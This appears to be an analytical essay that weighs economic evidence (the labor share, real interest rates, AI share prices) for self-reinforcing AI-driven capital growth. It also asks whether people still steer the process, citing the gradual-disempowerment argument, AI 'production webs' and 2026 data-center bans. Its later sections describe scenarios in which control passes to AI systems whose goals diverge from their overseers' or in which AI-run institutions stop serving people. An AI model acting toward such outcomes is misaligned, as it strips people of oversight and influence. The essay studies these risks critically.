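The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share of American businesses outside farming at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the high as 66.2%, at the end of 1960. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000, so the share has since fallen about 11 points, or 0.4 points a year. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001.

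The latest changes in the labor share are small enough that revisions can alter which quarter is the record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the second quarter at 52.8%, then a record low. A revision in the autumn must have raised that figure, because the bureau now describes the third quarter's 53.0% as the lowest. Over the year to that quarter, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation while output per hour rose by 2.1%, so workers were better off even as their share declined.

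A broader measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which it was below half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) adds that corporate profits reached a record share.

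Capital does not receive the other half. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, which DiSalvo and York wrote for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, breaks down each dollar of income in the second quarter.

| Where each dollar went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 50.4 |
| Replacing worn-out capital | nearly 17 |
| Profits after tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 |
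| Income of business proprietors and partners | 6.7 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

Employees receive 68.3% of what remains after depreciation and these taxes, owners of capital 22.6%, and proprietors 9.1%. According to DiSalvo and York, the labor share rose from about 69% in the late 1940s to 75% in the 1970s, then fell back to about where it started.

That description is misleading, because proprietors received about 18% of net income in the late 1940s, twice as much as today, and many of them were farmers who lived off their own work. DiSalvo and York cite research finding that proprietors' income is mostly pay for labor. If all of it is counted as labor income, labor's share fell from about 87% to 77%, and capital's rose from 13% to 22.6%. They are right that capital doesn't receive half of income, but more than half of the rise in its share came after 2000.

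Gross and net shares can move in opposite directions. Imagine a firm with $100 of income that pays $60 in wages and sets aside $15 to replace worn-out buildings. It then switches to computers, which wear out faster, so it pays $55 in wages and sets aside $25. The gross labor share has fallen from 60% to 55%, but the net share has risen from 71% to 73%, because profit fell proportionally more than wages, from $25 to $20. An economy that buys more chips and software tends to have more depreciation, so a decline that appears only in the gross share is poor evidence that owners are gaining at workers' expense.

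Taxes, housing and self-employment also make the labor share harder to interpret. A new tariff lowers labor's share of gross income without raising capital's income. The national accounts also count as income the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes, 3.6 cents of each dollar, so higher rents can look like a gain for capital even though houses don't replace workers. The bureau's business measure excludes this housing. It also excludes government and nonprofit organizations, and including them would raise the share.

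The bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the average hourly pay of employees for their work, and it counts the rest of their income as capital income. DiSalvo and York estimate that this method assigned less than a fifth of proprietors' income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today. Given the size of that income, the change could account for roughly 2.5 percentage points of the decline in the bureau's measure.

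Abroad, the fall has been smaller. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reports International Labour Organization estimates that labor's share of world income fell by 1.6 percentage points from 2004, including 0.6 points between 2019 and 2022, and then leveled off. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* explains that this measure includes the labor income of the self-employed, which is essential in countries where few people have an employer. The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* also finds that the share fell between 2015 and 2025.

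### Causes older than AI

Most of the American decline happened before modern AI could have caused it. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that in 2022 the labor share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, according to an abstract reprinted in Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026). ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. In DiSalvo and York's net figures, capital's largest gain came in 2020 and 2021.

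Market power can lower the labor share even if machines replace no workers. If a firm spends $60 on wages and $30 on machines and makes $10 in profit, workers receive 60% of its income. If its rivals close and it raises prices enough to make $20 in profit, they receive about 55%. The national share can also fall even if no firm's own share changes. Two firms of equal size that pay workers 70% and 40% of income have an average labor share of 55%, which drops to 47.5% if the second firm captures three quarters of the market. In several rich countries, business has shifted toward highly profitable "superstar" firms with low labor shares.

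Market power and capital feedback should have different effects on investment. A firm with market power can profit by restricting its output, so it has less reason to buy machines. Under capital feedback, the labor share falls because machines are multiplying. The current boom in data centers makes the two harder to tell apart, because AI companies are investing heavily while chip makers earn very high profits from a shortage.

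Trade can affect the labor share when a company moves its factories abroad and keeps its designers and brands at home. The labor share of its American business may fall even though its supply chain employs as many people as before.

The explanation closest to capital feedback is cheaper equipment, in which firms replace workers as computers and machines fall in price. But if capital and labor are gross complements, cheaper equipment should raise the labor share. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital is not highly substitutable for labor in the United States. The labor share could still fall if computers took over particular tasks, such as filing and bookkeeping, while the remaining work still needed people. The decline would then consist of many separate steps, with no feedback loop driving it further.

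Accounting rules also affect the measured labor share. The United States began counting business spending on software as investment in 1999, and spending on research and development in 2013. If a firm with $100 of sales pays $60 to production workers and $10 to researchers, its labor share is 70% when research counts as an ordinary expense. When research counts as investment, the firm has also produced $10 of intellectual property, so its output is $110 and its labor share is 64%. Statisticians apply such changes to past years too, but the effect grows as firms spend more on research.

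*Understanding the Transatlantic divide in labor income shares* (Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues, 2026) finds that the labor share in major euro area economies declined for two decades from the 1980s and then stabilized, whereas the American share fell sharply after 2000. It attributes the European pattern to changes in labor market institutions and labor supply. Both regions had access to the same computers, so if cheaper technology were the main cause, the two shares should have fallen at about the same time.

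Economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed, but together they lowered the American labor share by about 0.4 percentage points a year for two decades before AI could do much work. The same causes could therefore explain a further decline at that pace.

### Could the labor share fall to zero?

In their essay on inequality, Trammell and Patel accept that accumulating capital has not enriched its owners at workers' expense in the past. They compare capital to water in a desert. The owner of an oasis earns more by digging another, but if every owner keeps digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and their combined income falls. Similarly, adding machines has lowered the return on machines and raised wages. They argue that once robots can operate without workers, robots will stay useful as their numbers grow, and capital's share of income will approach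 100%.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share is plausible but that a share of 100% requires much more. People build more machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward its owner for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI equipment might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better models make it obsolete, and that savers might want another 3%. Machines would then have to earn 33% of their value each year, no matter how many already existed.

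Accumulation could stop before the labor share reaches zero. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, the return on capital starts at 15% a year, and owners need 10% to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting, then accumulation stops when capital has quadrupled and the return has fallen to 10%. The labor share falls from 67% to 50% and stays there. If the return starts above 30%, however, it never falls to 10%, so accumulation continues and the labor share heads toward zero. The dispute therefore depends on how productive machines are as well as how easily they replace workers.

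If machines could do all the work, the return on capital would probably stay above what savers want for a long time, as Albrecht's condition requires. Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year for fully automated industry already allows for replacing worn-out equipment, and even if obsolescence took away another 0.3, the return would be far above that level. Accumulation also doesn't have to continue forever, because with perfect substitutes the labor share was down to 2% in under 14 years.

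Albrecht also claims that perfect substitution would make labor worthless. It does not in Trammell and Korinek's equation, because each worker still produces B, and the labor share falls only as the number of machines grows. The reply is more convincing about the transition, when AI might for years replace workers in many jobs but not in others. The capital share could then settle at 60% or 70% until technology improved further.

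Trammell and Patel also think that only a global, progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means that machines must earn 10% before it, so people build fewer machines and wages fall. The objection is serious while workers depend on machines to be productive. But once wages are a tiny part of income, most people would lose little from lower wages and could gain a great deal from the tax revenue. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the tax would still slow growth.

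Labor may also keep a large share if people go on paying for human work that machines can do. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts and religious services. Trammell and Patel respond that automation can be full even if people keep some jobs, as long as each human service has a machine-made alternative. Customers must also consider the two similar enough that they don't rapidly shift their spending toward the human one as machine-made goods become plentiful.

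If machine-made output grew a hundredfold and the amount of human work stayed the same, human services could keep half of all spending only if their prices rose a hundredfold relative to machine-made goods. A haircut that now costs as much as a pair of shoes would cost as much as a hundred pairs. People might well pay that for a nurse, a priest or a favorite singer, but probably not for most of what workers do today. Horses are a discouraging precedent because they do a much smaller share of the work than they did before cars, although Trammell and Korinek point out that spending on them has not approached zero. The argument gives a good reason to expect that some people will still have well-paid jobs, but a weaker one to expect labor to keep most of national income.

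### What kind of decline would favor capital feedback?

Either capital feedback or older causes could produce a slow decline in the labor share. In the version of Nordhaus's model used earlier, with an elasticity of 1.25, the share falls by about 0.5 points a year in the first decade, hardly faster than it has fallen since 2000. With an elasticity of 2 and a stock of machines growing by 25% a year, it would fall by about three points a year. A reasonable threshold for identifying capital feedback is therefore a fall of two points a year for at least five years. The share would then lose ten points, nearly as much as it has lost in the past 25 years.

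The fall in the labor share would have to appear in the net share, with housing excluded and proprietors' income treated consistently. It would also have to persist as the stock of machines grew, since the labor share would recover after a temporary burst of automation. Market power would be a poor explanation if owners kept adding machines rapidly and the return on each one did not fall.

Capital feedback should lower the labor share inside typical firms in mining, metals, machine tools, electronics and construction, and inside their suppliers abroad. An intelligence explosion would probably lower it first in software and research, while factories and building sites still needed workers. The labor share is less useful for identifying hyperbolic growth, because in Davidson's version AI does most of the work and the share should fall much as it would under capital feedback.

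The industries that make machines still need more human work as they grow. In American durable manufacturing, which includes metals, machinery and electronics, output rose 3.8% and hours worked rose 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. One year's figures can't establish a trend, and imported parts make them harder to interpret. But if these factories had begun to multiply without human labor, their output should have grown much faster than hours worked.

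## Do interest rates and share prices show that investors expect explosive growth?

Investors as a whole do not seem to expect explosive growth within the next decade. If they did, the US government would have to pay far more to borrow. In early December 2026, its ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded 2.95% a year above inflation (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). That is high for the past 15 years, but about what a standard rule linking interest rates to growth gives for an economy growing at an ordinary 2%.

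### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Someone who earns $50,000 today and expects $500,000 in ten years has little reason to save and a good reason to borrow. If most people expected their incomes to grow this much, borrowers would have to offer very high rates to find any lenders. Companies would also compete harder for funds. If automated factories could expand by 59% a year, as Binder estimates, their owners could pay lenders far more than 3% and still make a profit.

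Economists summarize the saver's side in the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the extra return people want just for waiting. The last constant, θ (theta, here unrelated to Nordhaus's capital share), measures how strongly people want to smooth their consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. With θ at 2, growth of 30% would give 61%.

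Most investors are unsure about the future, and a small chance of explosive growth has a surprisingly small effect. In the table, growth is 2% for seven years and may then jump to 30%, with ρ = 1% and θ = 1.

| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| Certain | 11.4% |

The effect is small because people value the bond mainly for the futures in which they will need the money, and in an explosion they would already be rich. A yield near 3% is therefore strong evidence that investors do not widely believe an explosion is likely by the mid-2030s, but only weak evidence against their believing the chance is one in ten, because ordinary causes can easily move yields by half a percentage point.

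### Do real rates follow growth expectations?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, applied this reasoning to AI. 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

The argument depends on real rates rising with expected growth, but earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), by Chow and colleagues, uses inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expectations from many countries, and finds that long-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. Many of the earlier studies used short-term rates, which depend heavily on central banks, so long-term rates are a better test.

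Even so, growth expectations in these countries differ by a few percentage points at most. The data support the idea that rates rise with expected growth, but they can't show that 30% growth would bring a rate near 31%.

### Bond yields fell when new AI models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, study bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on some long-term government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen.

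To check whether this was luck, they picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, movements as extreme as the real ones occurred within 15 trading days of the random dates about 4% of the time, and within 30 trading days 13% of the time. The result is therefore suggestive but not overwhelming.

Andrews and Farboodi then divide the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that seemed to be good news about AI progress, which makes coincidence less likely.

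In their simplest model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Investors who started out expecting 2% growth would have ended up expecting 0.5%, which is hard to believe. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points in total. But then investors in 2022 must have put that chance at 2.9% a year or more, or nearly 60% over 30 years. That doesn't fit the low long-term rates that Chow and colleagues found soon afterward.

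Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that their model is restrictive and discuss several other explanations. Good news about AI may enrich wealthy people who save much of their gains, and their savings push rates down. It may also make government debt look safer, because faster growth would raise tax revenue, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this second explanation. The study gives fairly good evidence that AI news affects the bond market, but not that bond investors expect explosive growth.

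### Why are real yields high in 2026?

Real yields have risen since the study ended. At an auction in July, the yield on ten-year inflation-protected bonds was 2.438%, the highest since 2008, according to Eastmoney's *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026). The yield has since risen by another half a percentage point. The Stanford tracker counts high real rates as mild evidence of transformation, but high rates have several other possible causes.

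Government borrowing is the most obvious other cause of higher bond yields. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, puts the US deficit at about $1.9 trillion for the year, or 6% of GDP. Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August. If they kept up that pace all year, the government would borrow more than five times as much. Central banks have also stopped the bond purchases that used to hold yields down.

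Inflation explains less of the rise in yields than one might expect. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), ordinary ten-year bonds yielded 5.07% on December 2 and inflation-protected ones 2.91%, so investors were getting about 2.2 percentage points to cover inflation. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that this compensation rose only slightly between the end of 2025 and mid-October. Fear of inflation can still raise real yields if investors think the central bank will respond with higher interest rates, and the same analysis attributes much of the rise in yields to expected short-term rates.

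Strategists at ING bank attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly by raising growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). If AI had raised real yields by 0.2 percentage points in this way, the Ramsey rule with θ at 1 would imply only 0.2 points of extra growth a year, which an ordinary technology boom could easily produce.

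Markets have not reacted consistently to bad news about AI. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, reports that ten-year yields fell by 0.09 percentage points in one day in October during a scare about AI, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. But when AI shares fell sharply in early November, long-term yields did not fall with them. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treats this as a natural experiment and concludes that deficits kept yields from falling. One week is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since a strong jobs report was pushing yields up at the time. Brooks's comparison with the technology boom around 2000 is more convincing, because companies borrowed far more relative to their savings then than they do now, while today's government deficit is unusually large.

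### What AI share prices can and can't show

Expecting explosive growth does not necessarily make shares more valuable. Suppose a company's profits will grow at rate g forever, in line with the economy, and investors discount them at the real interest rate r. The company is then worth next year's profit divided by r − g. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, r − g is always 1%, so the shares are worth 100 times next year's profit whether growth is 2% or 30%. With θ at 2, they are worth about 33 times next year's profit at 2% growth but only about three times at 30%. Real investors also want a reward for risk, but faster growth still both raises future profits and makes investors discount them more heavily.

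The shares of an AI company or a chip maker could still soar if investors expected its profits to outgrow the economy, which can happen without an explosion. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi note that AI companies could make large profits by doing people's work slightly more cheaply, with little effect on growth. Share prices could also be high because buyers hope to resell at a higher price, as in a bubble. And they could be low even if an explosion were near, since shareholders gain nothing if AI kills them. This is the main argument Chow and colleagues make in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*.

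Comparing several prices is more informative than looking only at AI shares. The appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that if investors expected transformative AI, interest rates would be high, AI companies and the inputs AI needs would be expensive, and companies that AI could replace would lose value. The table extends this idea to the rival explanations.

| | Expected explosion | Expected ordinary profits | Bubble |
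|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real rates | Rise by several points | Rise a little, if at all | Rise a little while companies borrow, then fall |
| Shares of companies that AI could replace | Fall in most industries | Fall in a few industries | Change little, or recover when the bubble bursts |
| Later profits of AI companies | Grow far beyond past booms | Roughly justify the prices | Fall well short |

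Real rates are the most useful of these for now, and they have not risen nearly enough to suggest that investors expect an explosion soon. Ordinary profits or a bubble therefore explain high AI share prices better. Only later profits can distinguish the two, but strong earnings accompanied the record share prices of August 2026, which suggests that ordinary profits explain at least part of the rise. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear pattern in Nvidia's share price or the wider US stock market around model releases, even those that seemed to be good news.

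Companies' spending may reveal more optimism than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless they expect profits to grow in line with their investment. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, Wachter and Wachter's model implies that these companies expect high but very uncertain growth in the whole economy. But a company may also invest heavily because it fears losing customers to a rival, in which case its spending shows little about economic growth.

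### Could the market be wrong?

Bond investors may know little about AI. Many of them mostly study deficits and central banks, and people in Silicon Valley have long expected faster growth than interest rates imply. The usual reply is that only a few investors need to be right, because they can profit by betting against everyone else until prices adjust. For example, if the real yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 3% to 5%, its price would fall by about 45%, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit.

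This reply works better for the shares of a single chip maker than for government bonds. The bond market is so large that a few investors can hardly move it, and they might lose money for years before others agreed with them. If others never agreed, the bet would pay off only once the explosion had begun, when the money would be of little use because the investors would already be rich or dead. So interest rates reflect what the investors with most of the money believe, and those investors could be badly mistaken.

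Even well-informed investors might not push rates up. Chow and colleagues assume that people expect to share in the growth, but someone who expects AI to take their job has a reason to save more. The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions in two papers. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people race to buy a stake in AI before it replaces their labor, which drives interest rates up, according to Blockworks. In his later model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

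This is the best objection to using interest rates as a forecast, because if it is right, investors could expect very fast growth while safe yields stay low. It is less convincing for growth of 30% a year from machines that anyone can buy. Few people would lend to the government at 3% if they could buy a share of a factory that doubled every year or two, unless they thought the factory was very risky or its owners would keep the gains.

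Fear of catastrophe should raise real interest rates, just as hope of explosive growth does, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Under the Ramsey rule, a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate. Andrews and Farboodi show that one can't tell from bond prices whether investors expect extinction or unlimited abundance, because an extra dollar is worthless in both. This ambiguity would matter a great deal if real yields rose to 8% or 10%, but at 3% there is little sign that investors expect either.

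### Why prices can't identify the loop

The growth rate in the Ramsey rule could come from robots building robots, from more people and ideas, or from AI improving AI. If investors became certain of 30% growth, they would want about the same interest rate in each case. A bond yield could therefore rise to 31% without showing which of these was causing the growth, even though Land regards financial markets as the way capital measures itself.

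Relative share prices might hint at which kind of growth investors expect. Investors who expected capital feedback should bid up shares in makers of machine tools, metals and robots, while those who expected an intelligence explosion should first bid up shares in AI developers and chip makers. However, low share prices for machine-tool makers would not show that investors had ruled out capital feedback, because these companies could multiply their output a hundredfold and still be a poor investment if new competitors kept driving prices down.

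## How could we tell whether human purposes still steer the process?

Human purposes steer a process if changing what people want would change how the process goes. While most people want growth, rising output and investment show little about who is in control, because both could rise whether or not people were steering. Attempts to slow or redirect the process are much better evidence.

### Control in the three accounts

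In Land's account, capitalism grows only in order to grow, and mankind is its "temporary host, not its master". This doesn't require machines that want anything, just as a virus uses its host's cells to make more viruses without wanting to. On this view, the people who build a data center may all have their own reasons, but the main result of their work is more capital.

Land also claims that people will tend to respond too late, because deliberation takes time and acceleration leaves less and less of it. Current figures make this plausible. If a law takes three years to pass and AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold, before it passes. But a law doesn't have to keep pace with AI if it sets a limit in advance.

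The equations of hyperbolic growth leave out what people want, so they can hold whether or not human purposes steer the process. In an intelligence explosion, control depends on the AI systems' goals. If those goals match the intentions of the people directing the systems, those people stay in charge and may gain enormous power over everyone else. Otherwise, control passes to the AI.

People could also lose control while every AI system follows its instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any sudden leap in AI capability.

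### Why institutions serve people

Governments, markets and cultures give people much of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is partly because people influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people, which also gives them influence. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey the law without force. Even a dictator needs guards, who could refuse an order. People can easily underestimate how much being needed protects them, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

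AI could make people unnecessary without anyone planning it. A company whose staff check every decision is slower than a rival that lets AI decide. Employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but few such requirements apply to AI. Students have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

Institutions that don't need people have less reason to serve them. Governments funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens than governments funded by taxes, and a government funded by the profits of AI companies might behave the same way. AI would also be better than people at pursuing harmful aims that institutions already reward, such as making products addictive.

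Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the state pays everyone an income. People then rely on the state for money when it no longer needs their taxes. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

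The weakest step in the argument is the inference that institutions won't serve people they don't need. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on pensions, partly because retired people vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the state still needs workers, who live alongside pensioners and expect to grow old themselves. The example shows that voting can protect people who are not economically necessary, but it doesn't show that voting would still protect people if almost nobody were economically necessary.

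*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is strong because most of the money for chips still comes from advertising, online shopping and older software, which depend on customers with incomes. If AI impoverished households before machines had other buyers, investment could fall, giving people time to react.

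Any measure of human influence also involves a value judgment, though narrower measures are easier to check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence) and notes that a score doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. A country run by ten people with obedient machines might score well even though most of its citizens had lost control.

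### How much of the output do people consume?

An economy that grew only for the sake of growth would reinvest nearly all its output. Kulveit and colleagues report that American consumer spending has been fairly stable at about 70% of output. AI investment is still too small to change that share much, since the hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 equals about 2.5% of American output. In Binder's estimates, an economy doubles every year or two only if people reinvest at least half of what it produces after replacing worn-out machines.

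However, people may reinvest a lot now to consume more later. The table uses the earlier example in which each machine can build one machine a year and 5% of machines wear out. Output starts at 100.

| Share of output reinvested | Consumption now | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 115 | 244 | 853 |
| 60% | 40 | 120 | 626 | 9,788 |
| 90% | 10 | 55 | 701 | 49,148 |
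| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People who reinvest 60% are consuming more after two years than people who reinvest 30%, and those who reinvest 90% have overtaken both within five. The last row is the only one in which consumers never benefit. So a low consumption share is compatible with human purposes, but it would be worrying if people kept postponing the benefit. American consumption fell to about half of output during the Second World War, a sacrifice people made for a goal they could reach, and rose again when the war ended. By contrast, a country might plan to reinvest 90% of its output for five years, then for another five because its rivals were still investing, and so on for decades.

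The consumption share can also fall while people get richer. If output grows tenfold and the share drops from 70% to 20%, people consume nearly three times as much, but four fifths of output goes to something other than their consumption. This is the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it would be a loss of influence even if few people complained.

### Sales without a human buyer

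*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots are the main producers and consumers in the world economy, and industries where robots serve robots drive share prices. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar idea from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, a "production web" of automated companies that tend to deal with each other because it is faster. An AI-run mine might sell ore to an AI-run smelter, which sells metal to an AI-run machine maker, which sells machines back to the mine.

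Purchases by AI agents are a sign of such a loop only if the chain of sales never reaches a person. An agent that orders groceries, for example, is buying them for the person who will eat them.

The network-adjusted capital share traces spending back through suppliers. To find a closed loop, economists would have to trace goods forward to their final users. Suppose machine makers sell 30% of their machines to producers of consumer goods and the rest to other machine makers. An investment goes through a little over three rounds of machine-making, on average, before it helps to produce something for people. If the 30% falls to 5%, it takes 20 rounds, and at zero the investment never helps to produce anything for people. In Böhm-Bawerk's example, a fisherman stops fishing for a day to make a net. If Land is right, such detours should keep getting longer.

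Economists could estimate the length of this detour from existing input-output tables, which record sales between industries. But national accounts record only whether a household, a company or a government bought something, not whether a person or a program made the choice, so they can't measure trade between AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of output separately from labor and capital. The sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, just over 0.1% of world output, are a crude substitute because they show what customers pay for AI rather than how much work it does or for whom.

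### Who makes the investment decisions?

Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. In 2025 they described both as measures yet to be developed, and ordinary business statistics include neither. The available evidence comes from individual companies, such as OpenAI's report that its staff still set the research priorities.

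Human approval is weak evidence of human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. If a manager approves all 1,000 purchases that an AI system proposes in a month, either the system understands the company's wishes perfectly or the manager has stopped reading the proposals. An auditor could find out which by secretly adding 20 proposals that conflict with the company's stated goals. The manager is still in control if they reject 18 of these, but not if they reject only one.

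Counting the people involved isn't a reliable test either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI chatbots can weaken their users' control over their own judgments and actions, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If such teams win because they are faster, and their output reflects the AI's values more than their human members' values, the economy could drift away from what people want even while every team still includes a person.

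Legal ownership is also a poor guide. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AI systems run and people own. It considers the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment, and replies that the returns from automating work must go to somebody anyway. Human owners would at least have a claim on the money. But Land expects property law to hide capital's independence, and a list of shareholders would look the same whether they directed the company or only collected dividends. A better test is whether spending changes after the owners vote for a new direction.

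### What happened when people tried to brake in 2026?

The clearest attempts to steer the process concerned data centers. On November 3, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures and backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where four communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts and five others banned all data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that pro-industry groups spent millions of dollars on the elections with little success.

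Opposition had already stopped or delayed many projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 such projects in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports $64 billion of halted investment in the third. The falling totals don't show that opposition weakened, because a delay matters much less than a cancellation and the three figures may not measure the same things.

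States have also tried to restrict construction. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in the year, and New York later introduced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that state and local governments are increasingly adopting restrictions before developers propose anything. This is good evidence against Land's claim that political decisions come too late, at least for decisions about buildings, because a town can ban large data centers in advance without having to understand the next AI model or respond to it in time.

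These brakes have worked locally, but the industry's total capital spending was still growing rapidly in the third quarter. One month is too short to judge the November votes. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers are fighting back with some success. They can also build elsewhere. If bans cover a tenth of planned capacity and developers move four fifths of that, total capacity falls by only 2%. A fair test would compare the capacity that companies finish in 2028 with what they had planned before the restrictions.

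*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) finds that these voters were angry about utility costs and pollution. Most were not trying to slow AI down. Someone who votes against a data center to keep electricity bills down succeeds even if the same chips end up in another state. The votes show that companies still need people's consent to build near them, which is one of the forms of dependence Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they can't show whether people could slow AI progress.

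Some AI company leaders called for a slowdown in 2026, but their companies kept building. Anthropic published its loss curve as part of an effort to pace frontier AI development, while committing to buy far more compute, and OpenAI also planned a large increase. This case shows that leaders' stated wishes are a poor guide to what their companies will do. It doesn't show that attempts to slow down fail, because the leaders called for a slowdown without carrying one out.

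Government limits on AI research and models would test this more directly than limits on buildings. In 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. This showed that a government could redirect the hardware even when chip makers lost sales, but Chinese developers kept releasing new models. The restrictions were also meant to keep the United States ahead of a rival, so they were as much a way to compete in AI as a way to slow it down.

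A clearer case would be if a government stopped a company from training or releasing a model that the company expected to profit from. If the company obeyed and nobody else built an equivalent model for years, the government would have slowed the process. But if a competitor released one within months, the government would have slowed only the first company.

### A race that no participant wants

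A race can continue against everyone's wishes even if capital has no goals of its own. Suppose two AI companies each value both slowing down at 3 and both racing at 2. Racing while the other slows down is worth 4, and slowing down while the other races is worth 1. Whatever one company does, the other does better by racing. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Their leaders could sincerely call for a slowdown while still ordering more chips.

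Economists call this a coordination failure, and it is a simpler explanation than Land's for most of what happened in 2026. Land could reply that coordination failure is how capital escapes human control. Kulveit and colleagues similarly think people could lose their influence simply by following local incentives. Both the economists' explanation and Land's fit a race that no participant can quit unilaterally, but they imply different outcomes if the participants could make a binding agreement.

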